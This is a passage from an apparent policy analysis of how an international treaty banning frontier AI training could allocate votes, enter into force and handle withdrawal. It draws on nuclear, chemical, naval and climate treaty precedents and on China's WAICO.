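Other work on the causes of proliferation gives reasons for caution. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, pointed out that scholars disagree about whether some states had weapons programmes and when they began. There are so few cases that changing a handful of dates can change a result. Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested many of the standard statistical explanations and found that few were robust or improved predictions. A government's record with other treaties is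 also an imperfect guide to its private plans for a bomb.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably reduced proliferation, though nobody can say precisely by how much. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all worked on nuclear weapons while they were members, so joining did not restrain every determined government. Universal membership could bring a similar benefit to an AI ban, but the ban would still need inspections and a way to respond to cheating.

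### Reserved seats at the nuclear agency

The IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, gives more capable states extra influence on its board but not control. Each year the outgoing board fills 13 seats. It chooses the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, then the most advanced member in each region that those ten do not cover. A conference of all members elects the other 22, with seats for each region.

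The IAEA's board usually decides by majority vote, and no state has a veto. In June 2025 it found, by 19 votes to three, that Iran had breached its inspection obligations. Russia and China voted against. Under the voting rules of the MIRI draft's Executive Council, China's opposition alone would have blocked the finding. The IAEA's board cannot impose sanctions, but it can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where China and Russia do have vetoes.

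Deciding which states are most advanced involves politics as well as technology. In 1977 the board gave the seat for Africa's most advanced member to Egypt instead of South Africa, whose nuclear industry was larger but whose apartheid government was increasingly isolated. A state can also qualify as advanced without having agreed to forgo nuclear weapons. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it regularly holds one of the seats for advanced states and so helps oversee other states' compliance with commitments it has declined to make. An AI treaty could avoid this by giving votes only to states that have accepted the ban.

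The IAEA also adjusts duties to what a state possesses. About 100 states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most of the usual inspection requirements. The original version did not require a state to declare what material it had, so inspectors could hardly check whether it still qualified. The board tightened the terms in 2005. A training ban could use the same approach for states with few chips. They might report their purchases once a year and admit inspectors on request, then come under full monitoring once their stock passed an agreed level. Suppliers' sales records would help show when a state had passed it.

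### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members by early August, among them Malaysia, Vietnam and Togo, and says any state may join.

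WAICO does not yet seem to be fully established. Its agreement comes into force after three ratifications, and by early December 2026 only China and Russia were known to have approved it. China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November, and Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree and may have confused the two. According to the Syrian news agency SANA, Pakistan's foreign minister expected the governing body to hold its first meeting in mid-December and said that about 50 countries had joined. China's foreign ministry, however, counted 38 founding members, as Yicai reported on 9 November.

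All members sit on WAICO's Council. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains that two thirds of them make a quorum. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 29 members, a quorum would be 20, and 14 of them could carry a decision. (Magliveras gives 13, apparently by rounding down.) With only the first three members, any two could meet and make decisions for an organisation open to the whole world.

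China has no formal veto in the Council, but it hosts the headquarters and has by far the most advanced AI industry of any member. SESEC says it is unclear whether the open structure will produce genuine pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards. A researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, considers China's bid to lead AI governance more aspirational than effective so far, but warns Europe not to dismiss it.

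WAICO's priorities are training people, matching countries that need AI technology with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work; it would not ban anything. A Kazakh government notice on the draft agreement says the organisation's work is limited to civilian AI and gives narrowing the technology gap as a reason to join. These aims show what many governments without frontier developers want, and WAICO could make those governments harder to persuade to join a ban. If China offered them technology through WAICO without asking for restraint, access to AI would be a weaker reward for accepting a training limit. But if China and the United States agreed on a ban, WAICO could help deliver the promised benefits. China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*.

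The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Main duties | Who decides | What less capable members receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states may keep nuclear weapons; the rest may not acquire them | Amendments need a majority of parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board | Peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament |
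| IAEA | Inspections, with fewer for states that have little material | A board of 35, with 13 seats for advanced states | Technical help |
| MIRI draft | The same training limits for every party | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, by consensus | Security benefits and access to AI infrastructure |
| WAICO | Cooperation, with no training limits | All members, by consensus or a two-thirds vote | Training, technology and joint projects |

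### What scores for openness leave out

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compare WAICO with 14 other AI institutions, declarations and laws. The paper was written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, a month before the signing. They distinguish clubs, whose members share certain values, from universal bodies, which admit any sovereign state. In their view, choosing a universal body over a club means accepting less cohesion and weaker shared principles in exchange for a broader membership.

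They read each body's founding documents and score its breadth from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal). They also score how much it emphasises certain principles, with 0, 0.5 or 1 for each, and combine five of these into an index of orientation:

(sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO scores 1 for breadth, meaning universal membership, and +2 for orientation, meaning a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. The Council of Europe's AI convention scores 0.4 and −1.5. Among the 15 cases, only an earlier Chinese declaration shares WAICO's combination of universal membership and strong lean. The paper concludes that WAICO would fill a gap among existing institutions.

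The index treats safety as the opposite of development, although a body can pursue both. A body that fully emphasised all five principles would score +1, as would one that fully emphasised development alone. WAICO's +2 could mean no marks for rights and full marks for everything else, including safety, or it could mean no emphasis on safety at all. The score therefore cannot show whether WAICO would support limits on dangerous training.

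Breadth measures who may join, not who decides. The body proposed in the MIRI draft would score close to 1 because it is meant to have global participation, even though two governments would run it. The scores also don't account for how much frontier training a body's members carry out or whether its rules bind them. Only one of the 15 cases, the OECD's AI principles, counts as limiting membership by capability, so the comparison offers almost no evidence about such limits.

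Guey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether other readers would assign the same scores, and that they scored WAICO on its stated plans. They gave it one out of five for formal structure, which awards one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The agreement signed in July would probably raise that score to at least four.

The paper also contains three predictions that have held so far: most members are developing countries, the agreement has no test of political values, and few members belong to the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mainly by advanced economies. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are in both. These results support the paper's account of which countries WAICO attracts, but they are not evidence that its members could agree on a ban.

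### The charge of a duopoly

The clearest objection to the MIRI draft's Executive Council is that two rivals would govern everyone else. The Tribune likewise warned that the September 2026 talks between the United States and China, a dialogue about stability between two powers, could become an effort to set rules for other countries. It noted that India was part of neither those talks nor the appeal that 22 leaders had launched days earlier, and urged the Indian government to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before the two powers settled those terms. At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

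The MIRI draft gives other governments specific reasons to worry. The United States or China could withhold approval for a Brazilian or French training run to protect its own companies. The draft also gives special support to American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance independently. Other members would have fewer means of checking whether those two countries were complying. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the risk is smaller than on the present course.

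Rivalry between the United States and China would give other countries some protection. According to the Tribune, their competition for markets would probably limit collusion and give countries like India some leverage. On a council that decides by consensus, the United States could protect its allies from unfair Chinese demands, and China could do the same for its partners. But neither would have much reason to protect a third country that threatened to overtake both.

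### Whether more votes would block action

Scher and colleagues defend the small Council as quicker to adapt. But whether more decision-makers would slow a treaty down depends heavily on whether each has a veto. Suppose every state has the same independent chance of supporting a proposal. The table gives the chance that the proposal passes under different rules.

| Decision rule | Each state 90% likely to agree | Each state 60% likely to agree |
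|---|---|---|
| 2 states, both must agree | 81% | 36% |
| 15 states, all must agree | 21% | under 0.1% |
| 15 states, two thirds must agree | 99.8% | 40% |
| 35 states, two thirds must agree | over 99.9% | 20% |
| 2 states with vetoes, plus two thirds of 13 others | 80% | 13% |

Fifteen states that can outvote a dissenter are more likely to act than two that each have a veto. But the United States and China would probably refuse to let others outvote them on how to regulate their own data centres, so the arrangement in the last row is the most realistic way to share power. Giving 13 other states a say barely reduces the chance of agreement if support is strong, but reduces it from 36 to 13 percent if support is weak.

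Real governments do not vote independently, since allies often vote together. Negotiators can also change a proposal until enough states accept it, which takes time that the table leaves out. Members of a wider council could also bargain over matters unrelated to AI. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) found that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent while it held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. A poor state with a vote on AI limits might attract similar offers from governments that wanted stricter or looser rules.

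The MIRI draft's case for a small council holds for urgent decisions, such as sending inspectors to a suspicious data centre or lowering a threshold after an advance in algorithms. It is much weaker for a decision to relax the ban, because delay does less harm there and a mistake might be irreversible.

### States that would suffer from systems they cannot build

About four in five people live outside the United States and China. An uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger them just as much, although most of their governments could do nothing to build or stop one. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. If the two governments on the Council took such a risk for an advance they valued, most of the people exposed would live in countries with no vote.

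Being exposed to the risks of AI does not entitle a government to vote on every decision. Nearly 200 states could not usefully vote on which building the inspectors should enter the next morning, and most have few officials who could judge a technical dispute about algorithms. But a country without frontier developers, such as Lesotho, can still have a legitimate view on whether its population should bear the risk of ending the ban. Lesotho also has less to gain than the leading states from being first to build a more powerful system, so its government might judge the danger more cautiously. It might still support relaxing the ban if it expected cheaper medicines or faster growth.

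A treaty could therefore use different votes for tightening and loosening its rules. The Executive Council, or a somewhat larger board, could lower a threshold quickly, without a general vote. Raising a threshold or ending the ban could require both the Council's consent and a large majority of all parties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partial precedent, because its demanding amendment rule prevents any group of powerful states from rewriting the treaty by itself.

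This division would answer the most serious part of the duopoly objection, that the United States and China might decide together to resume frontier training. But if both believed that they could now build more powerful systems safely, a majority of other states could keep the ban in place for years, out of caution or to demand payment. The two could then leave the treaty, and no voting rule could stop them. The other members' votes would matter most if the two countries disagreed with each other, or if leaving would harm them more than waiting.

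## The order of joining, entry into force and withdrawal

States join a treaty at different times, its obligations begin on a particular date, and members may later leave. The order of joining affects the terms, because early members write them and late ones have to accept them or use their growing capability to reopen them. It also affects the risk, because states that haven't joined can keep training AI systems while members hold back.

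### Beginning with the most committed states

Many international organisations begin small and grow. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that this can be rational, because the states that most want to cooperate can agree on demanding terms among themselves, then admit others once they are ready to accept those terms. Gilligan (2004) illustrates the reasoning with the Treaty of Rome, which six European states signed in 1957. If less enthusiastic governments had taken part, the six would have had to settle for shallower integration.

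An invented example shows when this works. Suppose five governments want limits of strictness 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1, where 0 means no limits, and each prefers whatever is closest to its own figure. Any change needs the support of two thirds of the members. If all five negotiate together, they cannot agree on anything stricter than 6, because the governments that want 3 and 1 would prefer no treaty to a stricter one. If the three that want the strictest limits start alone, they can settle on 8. When the other two join later, weakening the limit would take four votes, so the two strictest governments could block it.

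Under a simple majority, the advantage disappears because the two newcomers could vote with the government that wants 6 and lower the limit to 6, where all five would have ended up anyway. Starting small therefore preserves strict terms only if newcomers cannot vote them down. The MIRI draft meets this condition by giving newcomers no vote on amendments.

World trade offers some evidence that an institution weakens as its membership grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* estimates how much the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased trade among their members. The effect was largest when membership was smallest, and it shrank as more countries joined until it was no longer statistically significant. But it may also have shrunk because later members differed from the founders in ways unrelated to weaker rules.

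Gilligan argues that the trade-off between wide membership and strong commitments depends on every member having to accept the same terms. If states can take on different obligations, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others promise. A training ban has less room for different obligations, because a special allowance for one capable state could defeat the purpose of everyone else's restraint.

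The case for starting small also depends on the states left waiting doing little harm, eventually wanting to join, and not gaining bargaining power from the delay. European governments outside the Treaty of Rome could not undo the integration of the six by staying out, but a near-frontier state outside a training ban could undo the members' work. As algorithms improved each year, that state could also demand larger concessions for joining.

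Commitment is a poor guide to which states should join a ban first. Lesotho might be more committed than China, but its early accession would do little to delay a dangerous AI system. The argument for starting with the most committed states works better if it applies only to voting rights. Every willing state could accept the limits at once, but only some members could vote to change them at first. Those members would gradually extend the vote to other states as those states showed that they would comply.

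### Waiting for enough ratifications

A government that ratifies early risks restraining its own developers while its rivals continue to train models. A minimum participation clause removes that risk by delaying everyone's obligations until enough states have ratified. In the August 2026 model of an AI developer's choice, joining was better for the developer than staying out only when coverage was above 0.36. If obligations began only at that level, a government could ratify when coverage was 0.1 and lose nothing if no other state followed.

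The drawback is that any state whose ratification the clause requires can block the treaty. If each required state is 98 percent likely to ratify, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them ratify is 96 percent with two states but only 41 percent with 44. If each is 95 percent likely to ratify, the chance for 44 states falls to about 10 percent.

Delaying a ban on frontier training also carries risks. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that hardware will spread, the supply chain will loosen and AI will speed up AI research. A list of required states based on AI capability could also be wrong within two years, and negotiations can take much longer than that. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the START nuclear treaty of 1991 followed nine years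 of intermittent negotiation.

### The test ban's 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. It will take effect 180 days after all 44 states on an attached list have ratified it. The list consists of states that had nuclear power or research reactors and took part in the final year of negotiations, so it is a kind of capability test.

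The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. As of September 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, so like the United States it is now a signatory with no ratification in force.

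Johnson, a disarmament specialist, reports in *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force* that Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt pushed hardest for this rule. Of those four, only Britain has ratified the treaty and not revoked its ratification.

Several of the missing states are waiting for one another, because the entry-into-force clause, which was meant to reassure states that others would join them, gave each a reason to go last. Chinese officials told Johnson in October 2012 that China would ratify once US ratification was certain. They had considered going first but feared that the United States would take the gesture for granted and China would lose its leverage, as they thought Russia had when it ratified in 2000. Most of the people she consulted in India saw no point in reopening the debate until both the United States and China had ratified, and Pakistan had tied its accession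 to India's. The US Senate's rejection of the treaty in 1999 thus became an obstacle to ratification in China, India and Pakistan.

The rule may also have antagonised India, which objected during the negotiations to its ratification being made a condition of the treaty's entry into force. An article in The Strategist, *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, argues that the clause hardened India's approach to nuclear issues, and that negotiators should have brought the treaty into force and let India join later. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, though it had other reasons to test and might have done so without the clause.

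The treaty has still had some effect. The Korea Times reports that countries have conducted fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. However, inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, so they cannot check President Trump's late-2025 accusation that Russia and China tested in secret, which both deny. Seismic sensors can detect most nuclear explosions from a distance. Hidden training runs are harder to detect from outside, so a training ban stuck at the same stage would work less well.

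Johnson suggests that the states that have ratified could apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. An AI treaty could provide for this from the start, with inspections beginning in the United States and China once both had signed. Provisional obligations are weaker, because a government can usually end them by giving notice. But inspectors would gain access while legislatures debated ratification.

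### A number, a short list or a share

The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states, rather than by specific named states. It was to enter into force 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. Hungary became the 65th state to ratify on 31 October 1996, which set the date of entry into force at 29 April 1997. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996) reported that neither the United States nor Russia, the only two states that openly possessed chemical weapons, had yet ratified.

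The fixed date put pressure on the US Senate. A State Department spokesman warned that a late ratification would mean abiding by decisions the United States had not helped to make, while a prompt one would secure a seat on the 41-member Executive Council. The head of the American arms control agency warned that chemical companies could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in sales because of the trade restrictions on non-parties. The Senate gave its consent five days before the deadline, and Russia ratified that November. If the Senate had waited longer, the chemical weapons treaty would have started without the United States, whereas under the test ban's rule a reluctant state can stop the treaty by waiting.

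Requiring only a set number of ratifications carries a different risk for AI, since 65 states with hardly any chips could bring a ban into force while every frontier developer kept training. Other treaties have used conditions that fall between a long list of required states and a simple count.

| Treaty | What had to happen before it took effect | Who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 listed states ratify | Any of the 44 |
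| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and any 40 others ratify | Any of the three |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change | 55 states ratify, including industrial countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | Nobody at first, then Russia |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states ratify | Nobody |

Russia gained its veto over the Kyoto Protocol only when the United States, with 36 percent of the relevant emissions, refused to join. Without Russia's 17 percent, the remaining countries could not reach the 55 percent needed for the protocol to enter into force. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

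A training ban could similarly require ratification by states that hold a given share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent is in the United States and 10 percent in China. If the treaty required 80 percent, the United States could block it but China could not. Above 90 percent, either could block it. But nobody knows the total, so governments could argue for months about whether the members had reached the threshold. A requirement of 65 ratifications is easier to verify.

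It would be simpler to require ratification from only a few named states. An AI treaty could take effect once the two leaders, the United States and China, and a set number of other states had ratified it, and the rest could join later. Requiring both leaders to ratify gives them little extra power if the ban would fail without them anyway. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gave Peru and Bangladesh the same veto over its entry into force, though their refusal would have mattered much less to nuclear testing.

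### Middle powers before superpowers

Waiting for the two leaders to join first is pointless if neither will. In 2025 Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens proposed the reverse order, with middle powers forming a coalition and then pressing the superpowers to join. They argue that middle powers lack the means to win a race to superintelligence. If they do nothing, their best remaining option is to ally with a superpower and hope that it keeps control of its systems and respects their sovereignty.

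States would sign an agreement that took effect only once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its population. India and the European Union together would roughly meet both conditions. No single country could block the agreement by refusing to sign, and signatories would not have to confront a superpower until they had some collective influence.

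Once in force, the agreement would require members to restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Members would also publish red lines for dangerous research. As an outside state crossed these lines, it would face tighter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. Members would impose each measure together so that no member faced retaliation alone. They would also recognise a right to use force in self-defence in extreme cases.

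Each new member would increase the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out. In the final stage, one superpower could badly damage the other by joining, because the other would then be the last holdout, facing the rest of the world. Both would then enter an inspection system like the one in the MIRI draft.

The coalition's size requirement is based on markets and people, but the strength of its export controls depends on whether its members make chips or chipmaking machines. If it reached 20 percent without the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, it would have little hardware to withhold, whereas Dutch membership would let it withhold lithography machines. Naming at least one indispensable supplier as a required member would fix this, but it would give that supplier a veto.

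A reader of the proposal objected that the United States could pressure coalition members one by one instead of facing them as a group, and could make early defection attractive. A co-author agreed that this was a good point the first version had not addressed. He suggested very heavy penalties for defecting, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on governments being deeply convinced of the danger, including permanent domination by one or two superpowers.

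Compensating a member that the United States singled out might work better than imposing heavy penalties for withdrawal. Such penalties would discourage governments from joining, and a coalition that had just lost a large member would be in a weak position to impose them. Even with compensation, a government that relied on American forces for its defence would need to be very sure of the danger from AI before it risked losing them.

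Economic pressure could also fail when it matters most. The four-author paper concedes that a superpower that thinks superintelligence is close may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory. The reply to the objection says the coalition would probably have to use some of its penalties.

A coalition of middle powers could still be useful without coercing anyone. If its members bound themselves not to conduct frontier training, the United States and China would have fewer states to fear when considering a halt. Near-frontier states would also have committed before a halt by those two countries made it more valuable to stay out.

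### When an outsider advances

Whatever order states join in, some will probably be outside when the limits take effect. The naval treaties of the 1930s addressed this problem with an escalator clause. In the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted limits on their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept those limits. Article 21 allowed any of the three limited powers to exceed its limit if it judged that new construction by a power outside the limits had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would build and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase.

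Britain invoked the clause in 1936 to keep about 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it would otherwise have had to scrap. The next treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed that year after Japan walked out of the talks, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and had its own escalator clause. That clause faced a more serious test in early 1938, when the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it was not building anything larger and Japan refused. They invoked the clause and raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was building battleships of about 64,000 tons.

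The clause let the three members respond together to Japan's programme, which it had not caused, and keep some limits. Without it, they might have abandoned their treaty. But they were not preparing to fight one another, so none had much to fear from the others' larger battleships. In a training ban led by the United States and China, letting either country train more would also threaten its main rival inside the treaty.

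An AI escalator clause could weaken an outsider's incentive to pursue a banned capability. In the earlier invented example, a halt by the leaders doubled an outsider's expected gain from 0.1 to 0.2, because success would put it ahead of everyone else. If the leaders would respond by resuming training and overtaking it, success would be worth only 1 unit instead of 5. With a 4 percent chance of success, its expected gain would fall to 0.04, less than before the halt. The clause would also reassure governments that were reluctant to sign because they feared an outsider would pass them while they were unable to respond.

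This deterrent works only if the outsider believes the threat. The members would have to keep enough chips and staff ready to restart quickly, which would also make it easier for a member to train in secret. They would have to be willing to resume work they had banned because it might kill everyone. And a state training in secret would expect to finish before anyone invoked the clause.

If the main danger is loss of control, using the clause would make matters worse, because a second uncontrolled system does not defend against the first in the way that a second battleship may. In the earlier illustration, two dangerous training runs a year outside the treaty produced an 18 percent risk of catastrophe over ten years. If the members responded with ten runs a year of their own, the risk would rise to 70 percent.

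The naval clause also let each government judge for itself whether it was in danger. Under an AI escalator clause, a member that wanted to resume training would have a strong incentive to find a threat abroad, and the other members could then claim the same increase. Such a clause would probably restart the race.

A safer clause would let members respond by means other than training. If inspectors or intelligence services found that an outsider was advancing, members could tighten supply controls, give one another wider access to existing models for defence against cyberattacks, or offer the outsider better terms. This fits the MIRI Technical Governance Team's reliance on controlling supply. A government that cared more about military position than about loss of control would not be satisfied and might leave.

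### Leaving the treaty

Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a party can withdraw after giving twelve months' notice. During that time it has to cooperate in disabling its clusters of AI chips, so that it does not leave with the means to train a dangerous system. This condition is unusually strict, since most arms control treaties let a departing state keep its weapons and factories.

Requiring states to give up their AI chips when they withdraw would be hardest on the states whose departure would be most dangerous. A country without chips would lose almost nothing by leaving, while the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI hardware. That would discourage the United States from leaving, but might also discourage it from signing. The requirement would also work only if the departing state cooperated, since a government that had decided to train dangerous AI could expel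 the inspectors and keep its chips.

Finke (2026) describes a technical remedy in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper. Members could each hold a key to the others' AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop another's development by withholding its key. A departing state's chips would then stop working, whether or not it consented. But Finke does not rely on this, and assumes that great powers would keep to the agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputation.

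He would require only four months' notice, because he is planning for a different emergency, in which an outsider that used to be far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre. Members would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he sets the notice at that length. More than a quarter of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites had shorter notice periods.

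MIRI's twelve-month notice period guards against the departing state by giving the remaining members time to make it harmless. Finke's four-month period guards against outsiders. It lets worried members leave and resume training before an outsider catches up, so withdrawal works as a kind of escalator clause. He says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause at all if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

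His calculation also assumes a limit so high that a training run at that limit needs an entire frontier data centre, which takes months to build. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, an outsider would need only about a thousand H100s for 23 days and might already have somewhere to put them. Four months' notice would then be far too long to keep members ahead.

A shorter notice period would not necessarily help, because a government can always claim that events justify leaving. Many treaties allow a country to withdraw when it decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. North Korea cited hostile American policy when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal. Omitting an exit clause would not rule out withdrawal either. The Vienna Convention sometimes allows a party to leave after a fundamental and unforeseen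 change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's approach to the frontier could qualify.

### Deciding when to relax the limits

Members will be less tempted to leave if they can see how the restrictions might end. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological weapons and environmental treaties and found none that specified the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and it would end. The treaties mostly set out what happens when a state wants to leave early.

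Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed, while states with much less capability may remain outside. He considers this pessimistic, since the members would probably press the others to join. The assumed membership includes the United States, China and the Netherlands but omits Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. If those suppliers stayed out too, an outsider could acquire chips much more easily than Finke's description of less capable states suggests.

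In his scheme, the treaty caps training compute and raises the cap in steps when members meet agreed conditions. He judges possible conditions by whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether members can tell when they have been met (verifiability), how much freedom they leave governments (sovereignty), and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully (precedent). His ratings for six of these conditions are below.

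| Condition for raising or ending the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed expiry date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

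He considers accuracy the most important criterion, and progress in safety is the only condition he rates highly on it. But specialists have not agreed on what would count as enough progress. A council of experts might estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments could reject its estimate or care more about a different risk. An absence of incidents is easier to observe, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause one on purpose. Even if systems trained under the limits behaved well, stronger ones might not.

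Finke therefore suggests deciding later. The limits would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. If the members had not agreed on the conditions when the five years ended, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

If training methods kept improving threefold a year, a fixed compute limit would be 243 times too high after those five years. Finke acknowledges that a compute cap alone would not stop AI from improving. The members would need to lower the cap or restrict research, as the MIRI draft does, just to keep the danger from growing.

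The expiry date also gives leverage to a government that wants to resume training. It could reject every proposed condition and extension until the treaty lapsed, without having to persuade anyone that training was safe. If the limits instead continued until members agreed to relax them, a cautious government could block any relaxation. Continuing the limits is the safer default if ending a ban too early could be irreversible, but governments may refuse to sign a treaty that a single other member could prolong indefinitely.

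Finke mentions a variation in which only some of the members would need to agree for the next phase to begin. That would prevent a single holdout from deciding the outcome, but members would have to choose the deciding states before anyone signed. If those were only the United States and China, the rest would accept a ban whose end they could not influence.
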